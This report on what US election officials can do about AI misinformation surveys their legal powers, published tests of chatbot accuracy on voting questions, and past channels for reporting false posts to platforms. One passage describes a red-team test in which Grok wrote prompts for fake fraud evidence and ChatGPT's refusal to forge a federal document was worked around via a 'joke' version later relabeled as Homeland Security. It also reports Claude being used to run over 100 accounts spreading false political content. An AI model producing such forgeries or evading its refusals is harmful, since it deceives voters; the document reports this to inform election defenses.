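# What state and local election officials can do about AI misinformation

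## Who runs elections and where AI misinformation enters

State and local governments run elections in the United States, including those for president and Congress. They assign polling places, print ballots, apply registration deadlines and count votes, so most of the facts a voter needs come from them. But millions of people ask AI chatbots when and where to vote and how to register, according to *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) by States United, a nonprofit that supports state election officials. About half of American adults reported using chatbots in a Pew Research Center survey cited in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

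The same technology lets almost anyone make a convincing fake recording of a politician or a false notice in the name of a real newspaper. The term AI misinformation covers both wrong answers from chatbots and deceptive content that people make with AI tools. Election officials have little direct authority over the companies that build AI models and chatbots (AI developers) or the social media and video services that carry users' posts (platforms). Officials can write to these companies, give them information, sometimes regulate or sue them, and talk to voters. What an official can do depends on the office and the state.

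### Who can make rules, investigate, sue or speak

The Constitution leaves the "times, places and manner" of congressional elections to state legislatures, subject to any rules Congress makes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The State and Local Role in Election Administration* (2019), the state usually decides the rules, and counties, cities or towns carry them out and pay most of the cost. *Helping America Vote* (2025), a handbook from the National Conference of State Legislatures, counts more than 8,000 local election jurisdictions. The smallest have fewer than 100 registered voters, while Los Angeles County has more than 5.8 million. Three quarters of local election officials serve just 8% of the country's voters. The typical county or town clerk therefore works for a small jurisdiction and probably has nobody on staff whose job is to watch social media or test chatbots.

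Each state also has a chief election official, who is responsible for elections statewide. Thirty-seven secretaries of state and three lieutenant governors hold that role, according to *Election Administration & Security* from the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS). A board has the main authority in ten states and shares it with the secretary of state in seven more, according to Election Reformers Network's *Key Election Oversight Bodies across the States* (2026). The directors who manage state election offices have their own association, the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED). Neither association can bind a state or a company, but a company can talk to either one instead of contacting fifty states separately.

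Legislatures write most statewide election law, and governors sign or veto their bills. A chief election official can write binding rules only where the law delegates that power, usually to fill in details. The Louisiana Secretary of State's *Read Administrative Rules* describes rules that fill in the details of election laws that set broad policy. In Minnesota, for example, statutes require the secretary of state to provide absentee ballot materials, and a rule specifies what must appear on them, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Rulemaking*. Such rules can govern clerks, forms and ballots, but they can't govern AI developers unless the legislature first passes a law that covers them.

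The attorney general is the state's lawyer in most matters and the central official for court action. Attorneys general represent the state in election lawsuits, advise election officials and, in many states, prosecute election crimes, according to States United's *Elections Are Run by the States* (2024). Some also train local administrators. Stateline's *No more 'hypothetical situations'* (2026) found that Democratic attorneys general were teaching them the basics of election law before the midterms, out of concern about federal interference at the polls rather than AI. A secretary of state can sometimes sue too, asking a court to declare what state election law requires or to order someone to obey it.

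Powers to investigate and prosecute election crimes vary more. The Kansas Legislature's *Prosecution of election crimes* (2024) lets the local prosecutor, the attorney general or the secretary of state prosecute. Once one of them has begun a case, the others may only assist. The Iowa Attorney General's Office says in *Election Misconduct* that it alone is responsible for prosecution. Responsibility for investigations can be even less clear. Lindback (2023) found in *Bringing Guardrails and Structure to Election Fraud Investigations* that where state law doesn't assign this responsibility, a county clerk may be free to take a suspicion to a local prosecutor, a state prosecutor, the state police or the sheriff. In Oregon, clerks send evidence to the secretary of state, who reviews it and forwards cases to the state prosecutor.

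Lindback wrote about accusations of voter fraud, registration fraud and tampering with machines. A clerk who hears of a fraudulent phone call to voters may be able to use the same channels. Those channels are much less useful to a clerk who finds that a chatbot is giving the wrong registration deadline, because a mistaken answer is not obviously a crime.

All of these officials can at least speak up. Even a clerk with no power to write rules or file a lawsuit can call the local newspaper, publish the right date or write to a company. Party politics complicates this, because a secretary of state who asks a platform to take down a post about an election may be a candidate in that election. According to Election Reformers Network, no state chooses its chief election official in a nonpartisan way, and 33 states elect theirs in partisan contests. In 2026, 25 secretaries of state were running for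 election, ten of them for higher office.

Federal help has also shrunk. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency once gave election officials training and free services, and a federally supported network passed them information about threats. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that much of this support is gone and that many officials would no longer trust it if it came back. Federal agencies that often attend the secretaries of state's summer conference were absent in July 2026, Votebeat's *Secretaries of state gathered against the backdrop of Trump's election speech* (2026) reported.

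### Chatbot errors and deliberate fakes

In the summer of 2024, after President Joe Biden left the presidential race, the chatbot Grok gave users of the platform X a false answer: that Vice President Kamala Harris could not replace him at the top of the Democratic ticket because ballot deadlines had passed in several states. Clapman (2024) described the episode for the Brennan Center in *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information*. Such errors can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and a similar one about a registration deadline could keep someone from voting.

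In an October 2026 newspaper column, *When It Comes to Secure And Fair Elections, Trust Matters*, West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, offered a plausible explanation of why chatbots give wrong election information. Deadlines change, legislatures amend laws, and procedures differ from state to state. A chatbot may draw on an old page, or on a general summary instead of the statute. Warner (2026) also cited a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' election answers incomplete, inaccurate or outdated.

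Chatbots had already come up at NASS's July conference in Rapid City, South Dakota. ABC News interviewed officials of both parties there for *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026), and their advice was much the same. Minnesota's Steve Simon, a Democrat, told voters to look for trusted sources and said "the most trusted source are people who administer elections." In 2023, Simon had publicly warned about AI amplifying disinformation, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota officials warn of danger that AI could pose to elections* (2023). New Hampshire's David Scanlan, a Republican, said the state was still telling voters to rely on local election officials, the secretary of state or the attorney general, but added that AI might eventually help officials get information to voters quickly.

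In Rapid City, Warner worried about what voters leave out of their questions to chatbots. Someone in Harrison County, West Virginia, might ask about voting in Harrison County without naming the state, and seven other states have a county of that name. The chatbot could give an accurate answer for Indiana or Texas, and the voter would have the wrong polling place. A developer could have the chatbot ask which state the user means. An official can only advise people to name the state or, as Warner's column suggests, to treat the answer as a starting point and check it with the county clerk or the secretary of state. The advice is sound, but it depends on voters checking an answer they may have no reason to doubt.

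Deceptive content starts with a person who wants to mislead. A common American example is the early 2024 robocall that used an AI-cloned voice of Biden to urge New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The call was a deepfake, which is realistic audio, image or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Fakes can also be about mundane details. CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), a guide for election staff, demonstrates a fake social media post, attributed to a real Virginia news outlet, telling voters they must pay for parking at the polls. Such a claim is hard to check in a small town, and the guide notes that it may be too minor to prompt an official correction.

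Officials can find false posts more easily than false chatbot answers, because anyone can see, copy and report a post. A chatbot's answer is private and may differ for the next person who asks, so an official learns of an error only by asking the chatbot or hearing from a voter. Chatbot errors are easier to correct, at least in principle, because one developer can change how the chatbot answers everyone and has no obvious interest in sending voters to the wrong place. The maker of a fake post may be anonymous, and copies can remain on other services after one platform removes the original.

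### From the developer to the voter

Whether an AI tool agrees to make a fake depends partly on its developer's safeguards. Norden's team at the Brennan Center tested this in 2026 by asking major chatbots to write a hundred prompts for generating false evidence of election fraud. Norden told Hendrix that most refused, but Grok wrote them. When the researchers fed those prompts to AI tools, every tool produced at least some deceptive material. Refusals could also be worked around. One version of ChatGPT declined to forge a document from a federal agency, then offered a joke version from a "Department of Hypothetical Security", labeled as fake. Another version of ChatGPT removed the label and changed the name to the Department of Homeland Security.

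At this stage, a legislature can regulate what people may make with such tools or what they must label, an attorney general can investigate or sue, and a chief election official can send the developer an open letter.

The fake then has to reach people, usually through a platform, though the New Hampshire call went out by telephone. AI can help with distribution too. CivAI's guide mentions that Anthropic, an AI developer, detected an operation that used the chatbot Claude to manage more than 100 accounts pushing false political content. The platform decides under its own rules whether to leave a post up, label it or remove it. An official can flag the post, which means privately asking the company to review it under those rules.

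Officials can publish a correction once the false content reaches voters, or explain the true procedure beforehand, which researchers call prebunking. Neither requires any company's help. Brookings, a research institute, recommends that state election officials run planned voter education campaigns to blunt AI-made falsehoods.

A chatbot's wrong answer usually goes straight from the developer's system to the voter, so there may be no post to flag. Grok is a partial exception because it also answers publicly on X, which belongs to the same business. Officials can offer the developer accurate voting information for the chatbot to use, or ask that the chatbot refer users to an official or nonpartisan source. Norden favours referrals, and told Hendrix that chatbots should show "a little humility" about voting questions.

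Federal law limits what a state can do by either route. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, generally shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* quotes the provision, under which a service may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of such content. The provision also protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith, but it does not protect them from liability for content they developed themselves. A state that sues a platform over a user's deepfake therefore faces a serious obstacle.

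A chatbot composes its own answers, and the Congressional Research Service considers it an open question whether Section 230's liability shield covers them. According to a February 2026 opinion piece in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes lower courts as reaching varying conclusions about AI and Section 230, but the rulings it discusses concern the moderation of posts and the use of AI to alter advertisements, which differ considerably from a chatbot telling a voter the wrong date.

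The First Amendment generally bars states from punishing or suppressing speech because of its content, unless the restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. This protection covers much false political speech. The amendment also bars officials from coercing private companies into suppressing protected speech, though officials may ask or persuade them to do so.

### Four yardsticks

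To judge any of these means, it helps to ask whether the company responded, how quickly, how many voters the action reached, and whether voters' beliefs or behaviour changed.

Evidence on whether a company responded is the easiest to find, because letters, replies and deleted posts can be documented. Measuring whether voters changed their minds requires a survey or experiment with a comparison group that did not get the correction or warning. Most election offices cannot run such a study.

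A company's response is also weak evidence of how many votes were saved. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100,000 eligible voters will see a false post saying that the election has moved to another day. If one in 20 believes it, and one in ten of those believers misses the election as a result, the post will keep 500 people from voting. Now suppose a clerk flags the post and the platform removes it after 90,000 people have seen it. The removal saves 50 votes, but 450 people still miss the election. If the remaining 10,000 people had all voted early, the removal saves none. A correction on local radio might have saved more of the 500 votes, even if the platform never responded.

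It is harder for a clerk to estimate how many voters have been misinformed when the source is a chatbot. The developer may know how many people asked about a deadline and what the chatbot told them, but the clerk does not. Even if the chatbot now answers the clerk's own test question correctly, a voter who words it differently may still get the wrong date.

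## What tests of chatbots on voting questions have found

To measure how often chatbots are wrong about voting, researchers have to ask them questions and check the replies. They have published such tests since February 2024. For 2026 alone, the reported failure rates range from 0% to 90%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as a failure, so the rates mean little without knowing how each test was designed.

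### How a test works

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested chatbots on 15 ordinary voting questions for each of ten states. The study was done for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation and extremism. Seven of the questions were much the same in every state, such as whether a voter can vote by mail. The other eight dealt mostly with the state's own rules and recent changes to them. The researchers consulted current and former election officials to make sure the questions resembled those that voters really ask.

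They then used secretary of state websites and other official sources to write a full reference answer to each question, including deadlines, exceptions and possible changes to the law. A language model compared the chatbots' answers with these references and flagged possible problems, and seven analysts graded the answers.

An answer counted as complete if it was correct and clear and covered what the question asked. Incomplete answers were right at their core, but a voter who followed one could still miss a deadline or a required step. Outdated answers gave rules or dates from an earlier election as if they were current. Inaccurate answers contained other errors, such as an invented requirement.

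An accurate answer can still mislead a voter if it is incomplete. Suppose a voter without identification asks what to do, and the chatbot correctly lists the accepted documents but leaves out the option of a provisional ballot. The voter may stay home, but a test that looks only for false statements would pass that answer.

### Officials as graders in 2024

Election officials can also grade chatbot answers themselves. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects (2024), a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, had state and local election officials, AI researchers, journalists and other experts rate answers from five models for accuracy, completeness, bias and harmfulness. A majority of the testers judged half of the answers inaccurate. The group also rated 40% as harmful, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2024).

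OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, making errors about 19% of the time, members of the project wrote in the Las Vegas Sun. It wrongly told Texans that they could wear a MAGA hat at the polls, a mistake that an election official would spot at once but a general reader might not. The sample was small, however. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* reports 130 answers, or 26 questions for each model, and does not present the sample as representative. The testers also used a software portal that the project had built, rather than the apps that voters use.

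Later that year the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a policy nonprofit, tested chatbots on voting with a disability. When its researchers asked for authoritative information, almost half of the answers included something incorrect, such as a wrong link. Chatbots also misunderstood terms such as curbside voting. Both tests are now out of date because developers have replaced all of these models.

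### Errors about how to vote

Chatbots have since improved on the simplest questions. In September and October 2025, States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries on how to register in six states and when the primary and general elections were. It found verifiable errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. A second test, in January and February 2026, used a longer list of questions, mostly about three of those states, and found no errors in 402 responses.

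The two rounds are not directly comparable because the questions and states changed. Midway through the second round, around February 2, Google also began answering many election questions with only a list of links, which can't get a deadline wrong because it doesn't state one. All 79 responses from one of the three test set-ups took this form. But ChatGPT kept writing full answers and made no errors, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

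In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models harder questions, about states picked partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. In English, 71% of answers were complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. Flawed answers totaled 29%, which fits the "nearly a third" that West Virginia's Kris Warner cited in October. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%.

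Some of the errors could cause a person to lose their vote. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. In Arizona, a voter whose signature doesn't match the one on file has five calendar days after the election to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. The deadline in November 2026 was Sunday the 8th, but counting business days would have put it on Tuesday the 10th. Other errors made voting look harder than it was. For Minnesota, models listed only registered Minnesota voters and notaries as eligible witnesses for an absentee ballot, although since 2024 any adult US citizen can be one.

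Chatbots' incomplete answers seem to have different causes in different states. In Arizona, no model gave complete answers more than 70% of the time, and the models scored fairly close together. The researchers concluded that all the models lacked current information that was easy to find, which election officials may be able to help with. Scores ranged from 30% to 83% in Ohio and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. Some models evidently had access to the right answers in those two states, so the weaker models were probably at fault, and only their developers can fix that.

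The wording of a question also affected the answers. Utah asks mail voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot envelope, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. Of the 36 answers to their three other questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained the signature check. An official who tests a chatbot by asking directly about a known problem may therefore get a better answer than most voters do.

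Every model did worse in Spanish than in English. Only 55% of Spanish answers were complete, and 18% were outdated or inaccurate. Most of the drop came from answers that left out information. The models gave complete answers 77% of the time when asked in English whether a voter could vote by mail, and 42% of the time when asked in Spanish. Minnesota had the widest gap of any state, with 77% of answers complete in English and 50% in Spanish.

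The largest test, conducted in the fall, covered 151,872 answers by seven AI products to questions about 63 House, Senate and governor's races. Gardner (2026) announced the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the work from a consulting firm. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's reporting for NPR, reports that in October, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one case, Claude gave voters in a Michigan congressional district registration deadlines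 later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

### Missing candidates and wrong districts

Chatbots have more trouble with who is on the ballot. In the same early 2026 round of tests, which found no factual errors, States United found that ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about governor's races, and Google's written summaries did so in 44.4%. Arizona had the worst results. At least nine people had declared for governor there and candidates were still filing, but every written answer was incomplete. A States United researcher told CyberScoop that a voter who gets two names may think only two people are running.

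For The Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six chatbots in October 2026. They asked for voter guides for addresses in every US county and analyzed more than 3,000 of the guides. ChatGPT included a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. Claude listed candidates for Wyoming's treasurer and superintendent of public instruction as if they were running against each other for the US Senate.

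The guides did not name the voter's congressional district in 48% of cases. When they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so roughly 11% of all guides gave a wrong district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, mainly because they usually gave no district. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reported that chatbots got basic information wrong as much as 48% of the time, which treats omissions as errors. The distinction matters because a voter who gets no district can look it up, while one who gets the wrong district may compare candidates who aren't on their ballot.

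### False claims of fraud

Chatbots do much better when the user brings up a false claim about election fraud. Even in the 2024 test by the AI Democracy Projects, the one question that every model got right was whether the 2020 election had been stolen. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote five leading questions for each state, such as whether hackers could get into its voting machines. The models refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in 1% and 2%. A language model graded these answers, and the analysts checked a 5% sample.

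The Brennan Center pushed chatbots harder in its 2026 study *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Co-author Norden told Hendrix that the team posed as people who sympathized with election conspiracy theories and kept challenging the replies. Every chatbot disputed every theory. Norden had expected them to give in because chatbots tend to agree with their users. But half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. Many broken links led to federal government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

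A chatbot can thus be right that machines did not flip an election and wrong about the details. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, this is probably because journalists and fact-checkers have written about the famous fraud claims for years, which gives the models plenty to draw on. A county's new rule on mail ballots or a new rumor about one polling place gets no such coverage. Five of the six models also failed to refute claims about illegal ballot collection in North Carolina. That result is harder to interpret because one of the questions concerned a real case there in 2018, so a cautious answer might have been right.

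Norden's team also showed chatbots AI-made pictures that seemed to support fraud claims, including pictures the same chatbots had produced. The chatbots often called the pictures real and sometimes made up a photographer. These errors matter because checking facts is one of the main reasons people ask chatbots about elections.

### Why the results run from 0% to 90%

In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection." The newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, explains that an answer could fail for a clear partisan lean or for citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. An answer could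 therefore fail even if all its facts were correct. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. For Grok the figure was nearly 52%, according to News Times (2026).

| Test (2026) | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February | Common voting questions, mostly in three states | A verifiably false statement | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting procedure in ten states with recent changes or disputes (English) | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
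| | | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
| IFPG, October, in Bot Mutiny | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan, October | Voter guides for specific addresses | Wrong district, among guides that named one | 22% |
| Brennan Center, August, in Hendrix | Election conspiracy theories | Factual error | One in three |
| | | Inaccuracy or bad citation | Half |
| Forum AI, May, in Bloomberg Government | Election news | Factual error | Nearly 36% |
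| | | Error, bias or poor source | 90% |

In three of these tests, a stricter definition raises the failure rate for the same answers. The rate also depends on the mix of questions. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, puts IFPG's error rate at 5.1% across all questions, compared with 13.9% for logistics questions alone.

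The way researchers reach a chatbot can also change the result. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through interfaces for programmers. These may lack the election safeguards and hidden instructions of the consumer apps, so a voter might see a different and possibly better answer. States United used the free version of ChatGPT and ordinary Google searches, which is closer to what voters do but left the study exposed to Google's change of format.

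Chatbots can also answer the same question differently each time. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question once in each language, and they warn that small differences between models or states may not be real. A single check can also mislead an election office. If a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline in 12% of conversations, a clerk who asks once has an 88% chance of getting the right date and missing the problem. A clerk who asks in ten new conversations has about a 72% chance of catching the error at least once.

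### How many people may get a wrong answer

The best evidence on the use of chatbots for election information comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults, not just voters, conducted from October 12 to 18. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% were using chatbots for this purpose. A Fingerlakes1.com news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots* (2026), adds that the share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Most people who used chatbots this way wanted to know candidates' positions (76%) or check something they had heard (71%), while only 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail.

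Other surveys give higher numbers because their questions were broader. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of voters told the polling firm Change Research in May that they planned to seek political information from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), about 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did at least occasionally. Pew's figure is the better basis for an estimate because Pew asked about one election, close to the date, and drew its respondents from a randomly selected panel.

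In a county with 100,000 adults that matches the national average, about 8,000 use chatbots for election information, and 3,200 of them ask about how to vote. If each gets one answer, and 12% of answers are outdated or inaccurate, as in the ten-state test, 384 people would get bad information. At the same rates, so would about a million of the country's roughly 270 million adults. These estimates count only people who ask about how to vote. Applying the 12% to everyone in Pew's 8% would give 2.6 million nationally, but it would treat questions about candidates as questions about voting procedure.

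The estimate is rough and could be too high. The 12% comes from states where errors were especially likely. It is also an unweighted average of six models, although ChatGPT is by far the most popular chatbot and OpenAI's model was the most accurate. Using IFPG's 5.9% for errors that could mislead a voter lowers the county's figure to about 190 people. Some of those people would check the answer, ask early enough to recover from the mistake, or would not have voted anyway. The number of lost votes must be much smaller, and none of these tests measured it.

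Other things could make the estimate too low. People often ask more than one question. If a voter asks five, and each answer has an independent 12% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 47%. The estimate also leaves out incomplete answers and the higher error rate in Spanish. It may also miss many people who see an AI summary above ordinary search results and don't think of it as using a chatbot. Six in ten adults say they read such summaries, according to Pew figures cited by States United. Pew relied on people's own reports. Harvard's Shorenstein Center is combining surveys with records of what people do online for its *2026 Voting Information Trends* (2026), which may eventually give a better count.

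The tests did not compare chatbots with the sources voters would otherwise use. A chatbot that is right 88% of the time could be an improvement for a voter who would have relied on an old web page or a mistaken friend. One researcher told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office. The researcher would have recommended an ordinary internet search a year earlier, but said AI tools were becoming increasingly accurate.

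### Whether published tests change chatbots

A published test can put pressure on a developer without any new law. The clearest response came after Schaul and Duncan contacted the companies in October 2026. Amazon said it had identified the cause of the errors and paused voter guides on its assistant, Alexa. OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT responded to requests for voter guides. These changes came quickly, but many people had already voted. Pausing the guides stopped the errors but did not give voters better information.

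Other companies promised less. Microsoft said it was looking into the results, while Google and Anthropic described their existing safeguards. SpaceX's AI business, which makes Grok, did not respond to The Washington Post or NPR. The Brennan Center contacted all the major AI companies on the day it published its study. Norden told Hendrix that the companies had been receptive so far, but he did not describe any change to a chatbot.

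States United's study was not designed to show whether testing caused the fall in its error rate to zero. Developers release new models every few months for their own reasons, and accuracy might have improved anyway. Google's reasons for switching to links are also unknown. When States United asked Google's AI about the switch, the answer mentioned accuracy, fewer made-up facts and making search more profitable, but a chatbot's answer is not reliable evidence of why its owner made a business decision.

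Researchers could use a fairly simple test to find out whether reporting a chatbot's errors gets them fixed. They could test the chatbot, report a random half of its errors to the developer and repeat the same questions a few weeks later. If the developer had fixed many more of the reported errors than the others, that would show that reporting made the difference.

Researchers and journalists ran all of these tests, with officials helping to write questions or grade answers. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that election officials also run their own checks by periodically asking chatbots common voter questions, recording the errors and reporting them through the developers' feedback channels. Even a small office could do this for its own deadlines and polling places. But Amazon was responding to a national newspaper about thousands of voter guides, days before an election. A county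 clerk with a list of five wrong answers has much less leverage, and may do better to pool results with other counties or send them through the state's chief election official.

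## Reporting false posts to platforms, 2016 to 2024

In 2020, a county clerk who found a false post about voting could send it to people who could contact the platform directly. Officials and companies had built these channels after the 2016 election, when a Russian organization, the Internet Research Agency, used social media to weaken Americans' confidence in their elections. Most of the channels had closed by the 2026 midterms, but they provide the best available evidence on whether private reports from election officials get a company to act.

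After 2016, no federal agency had the job of correcting false claims about voting. The Election Integrity Partnership's *The Long Fuse* (2021) explains that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could help protect election systems, and the FBI could investigate crimes. But the First Amendment protects much false speech by Americans, and intelligence agencies may not operate inside the country. State and local officials therefore had to deal with most false posts themselves.

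In 2018, California's legislature created an Office of Elections Cybersecurity under the secretary of state. One of its main tasks was to monitor and counteract false information about voting that could suppress turnout or cause confusion. The office had an annual budget of $2 million but only two employees in 2020, according to the nonprofit news outlet CalMatters. They searched public posts with tools such as Tweetdeck, which could limit a search to one area, and kept screenshots in a database coded by threat level.

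### How a report reached a platform

Any user could report a tweet, but Twitter had too many posts to check them all. It gave some government agencies and civil society groups a faster route, the Partner Support Portal. When an approved partner flagged a tweet, Twitter's moderators reviewed it and decided what to do. Election officials in at least 38 states had access, according to the Ninth Circuit's *O’Handley v. Weber* (2023), a federal appeals court decision about a tweet that California had reported. NASS also had access, and in 2019 it offered to submit reports for its members. In a 2020 email, it told them that reports through the portal would get "bumped to the head of the queue."

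The portal worked only for Twitter. For other platforms, officials could use the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), which the nonprofit Center for Internet Security ran with federal support. A clerk could send the center one report, and its staff and partners would pass it to the right companies.

In 2020, EI-ISAC also sent these reports to the Election Integrity Partnership. Two research centers, one at Stanford and one at the University of Washington, had formed the partnership that July with Graphika, an analytics company, and a laboratory at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The partnership opened a file, called a ticket, for each false claim. An analyst saved the post, looked for copies on other services and checked the claim against a statement from an election official, a news report or a fact-check. If the post seemed to break a platform's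 rules, an analyst or manager added the platform company to the ticket, and the company decided what to do about the post.

Alex Stamos, who then directed the Stanford center, described one case in the House Judiciary Committee's *Interview of Alexander Stamos* (2023). On October 3, 2020, a member of Kentucky's State Board of Elections emailed EI-ISAC about a Facebook page that posed as the board's own and asked people to report ballot irregularities. EI-ISAC opened a ticket, and a Stanford student found a matching website and Twitter account. The website's registration led to the owner of a marketing firm who had supported a losing candidate in the Democratic primary for Senate. The partnership reported the accounts to the platforms, which removed them for impersonation, and reported the website to Google's list of unsafe sites. It then sent its findings to EI-ISAC for the board.

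The board learned more from this exchange than it could have from a report button, including that the page was part of a larger operation. But the extra steps could also cause delays. Some tickets sat for hours, and a few for days, before anyone added the platform, though the delays got shorter as Election Day approached. Contacting a platform directly could be faster. On December 30, 2019, California's press secretary emailed Twitter about a tweet, and an employee replied before 8 a.m. the next day.

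### California's 98%

California's best-known figure comes from *VoteSure* (2020), an award application by the California Secretary of State's office. The office wrote that it had reported nearly 300 erroneous or misleading posts to Facebook and Twitter, and that the companies promptly removed 98% of them. The 98% is almost certainly from the 2018 midterms, because the application describes a campaign launched in October 2018 and refers to the 2020 election as still to come. The appeals court said the office announced the figure after the 2020 election, which makes it look like a result from that year.

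For 2020, the office gave CalMatters much smaller numbers. It said it had asked companies to remove posts 31 times, and they had removed or labeled the posts in 24 of those cases, or 77%. CalMatters (2021) obtained the office's tracking records through a public records request. They show that Twitter received 23 requests, removed posts in response to 15, added a warning label in response to one, and took no action on seven. Facebook granted every request it received.

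The posts from 2018 help explain the high removal rate. Some told people to vote online or said that provisional ballots don't count. Others told Democrats and Republicans to vote on different days. A moderator can check such claims quickly, and the companies' rules already prohibited many of them.

However, the removal of a post does not prove that the office was right to flag it. In 2020, the office reported a fifth-grade teacher who had written on Instagram, with a laughing emoji, that white millennials should "voter suppress and gerrymander" their conservative-leaning parents. The state's staff called the post a "clear example of voter suppression," and it came down. Facebook also removed a rideshare driver's joke about getting four "I voted" stickers by gaming the system. The state told CalMatters that the office had no training materials on recognizing misinformation. The only guidance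 it could produce was a document in which the Center for Internet Security asked officials to report anything false about the 2020 general election. If a company approves every request, including those about jokes, its approval rate mostly reflects how much it trusts the office.

Some serious cases stayed online. In Placer County, a political action committee built a website with a similar seal and the same colors and photographs as the county's official election site, and advertised it on Facebook. The state alerted Facebook, which eventually removed three ads, but by then they had been shown between 12,000 and 19,000 times. The site and its Facebook page were still up in January 2021, although the site had at some point added a notice that it was not official.

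### The partnership's 35%

The partnership handled 639 tickets within its scope between September 3 and November 19, 2020. Its own analysts opened 79% of them. The Center for Internet Security filed 101 (16%), most of which came from election officials. These were often about practical threats to voters. The center filed half of the tickets about fake official accounts and four of the nine about phishing, which means posing as a trusted body to collect personal information. In one case, Arizona voters got an email that appeared to come from a federal election agency and linked to a fake state website asking for their Social Security and driver's license numbers.

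Platforms usually responded when the partnership contacted them, though a response meant only that the company had confirmed it was looking into the ticket. Twitter responded to 185 of the 220 tickets it was added to (84%), and Facebook to 120 of 158 (76%). Google responded to 89% and TikTok to 90%.

The partnership wrote a program to check what the companies had done. On December 7, 2020, the program visited 4,832 links from the tickets. The platforms had labeled 21% of the posts, 13% were gone, and Twitter had put 1% behind a warning. The program detected no action on the other 65%.

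The 35% could be too high because the program could not distinguish posts deleted by the platform from posts deleted by the user. It could also be too low because platforms sometimes leave a post up but show it to fewer people, which an outside visitor can't detect. TikTok had removed 64% of the posts reported to it, the highest rate of action of any platform.

### How both figures can be true

| Record | What was counted | Who counted | Result |
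|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Nearly 300 posts | The office that flagged them | 98% removed |
| California, 2020 | 31 requests | The office that flagged the posts | 77% removed or labeled |
| Election Integrity Partnership, 2020 | 4,832 links | A program written by the partnership | 35% removed, labeled or behind a warning; 13% removed |

The gap is even wider for removals alone. Platforms removed 98% of the posts California reported in 2018 and 13% of those the partnership reported. Most of this gap probably comes from what each group chose to report. The examples California gave were mostly false voting instructions. Of the partnership's tickets, 72% concerned attempts to discredit the election's results and 21% concerned voting procedures. (A ticket could belong to more than one category.) A claim that the election was stolen is harder to disprove quickly than a wrong date, and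 in 2020 platforms often chose to label such claims rather than remove them. The partnership's results fit this explanation, because posts about voting procedures were the category most likely to disappear, and phishing and fake official accounts had the highest removal rates of any tactic.

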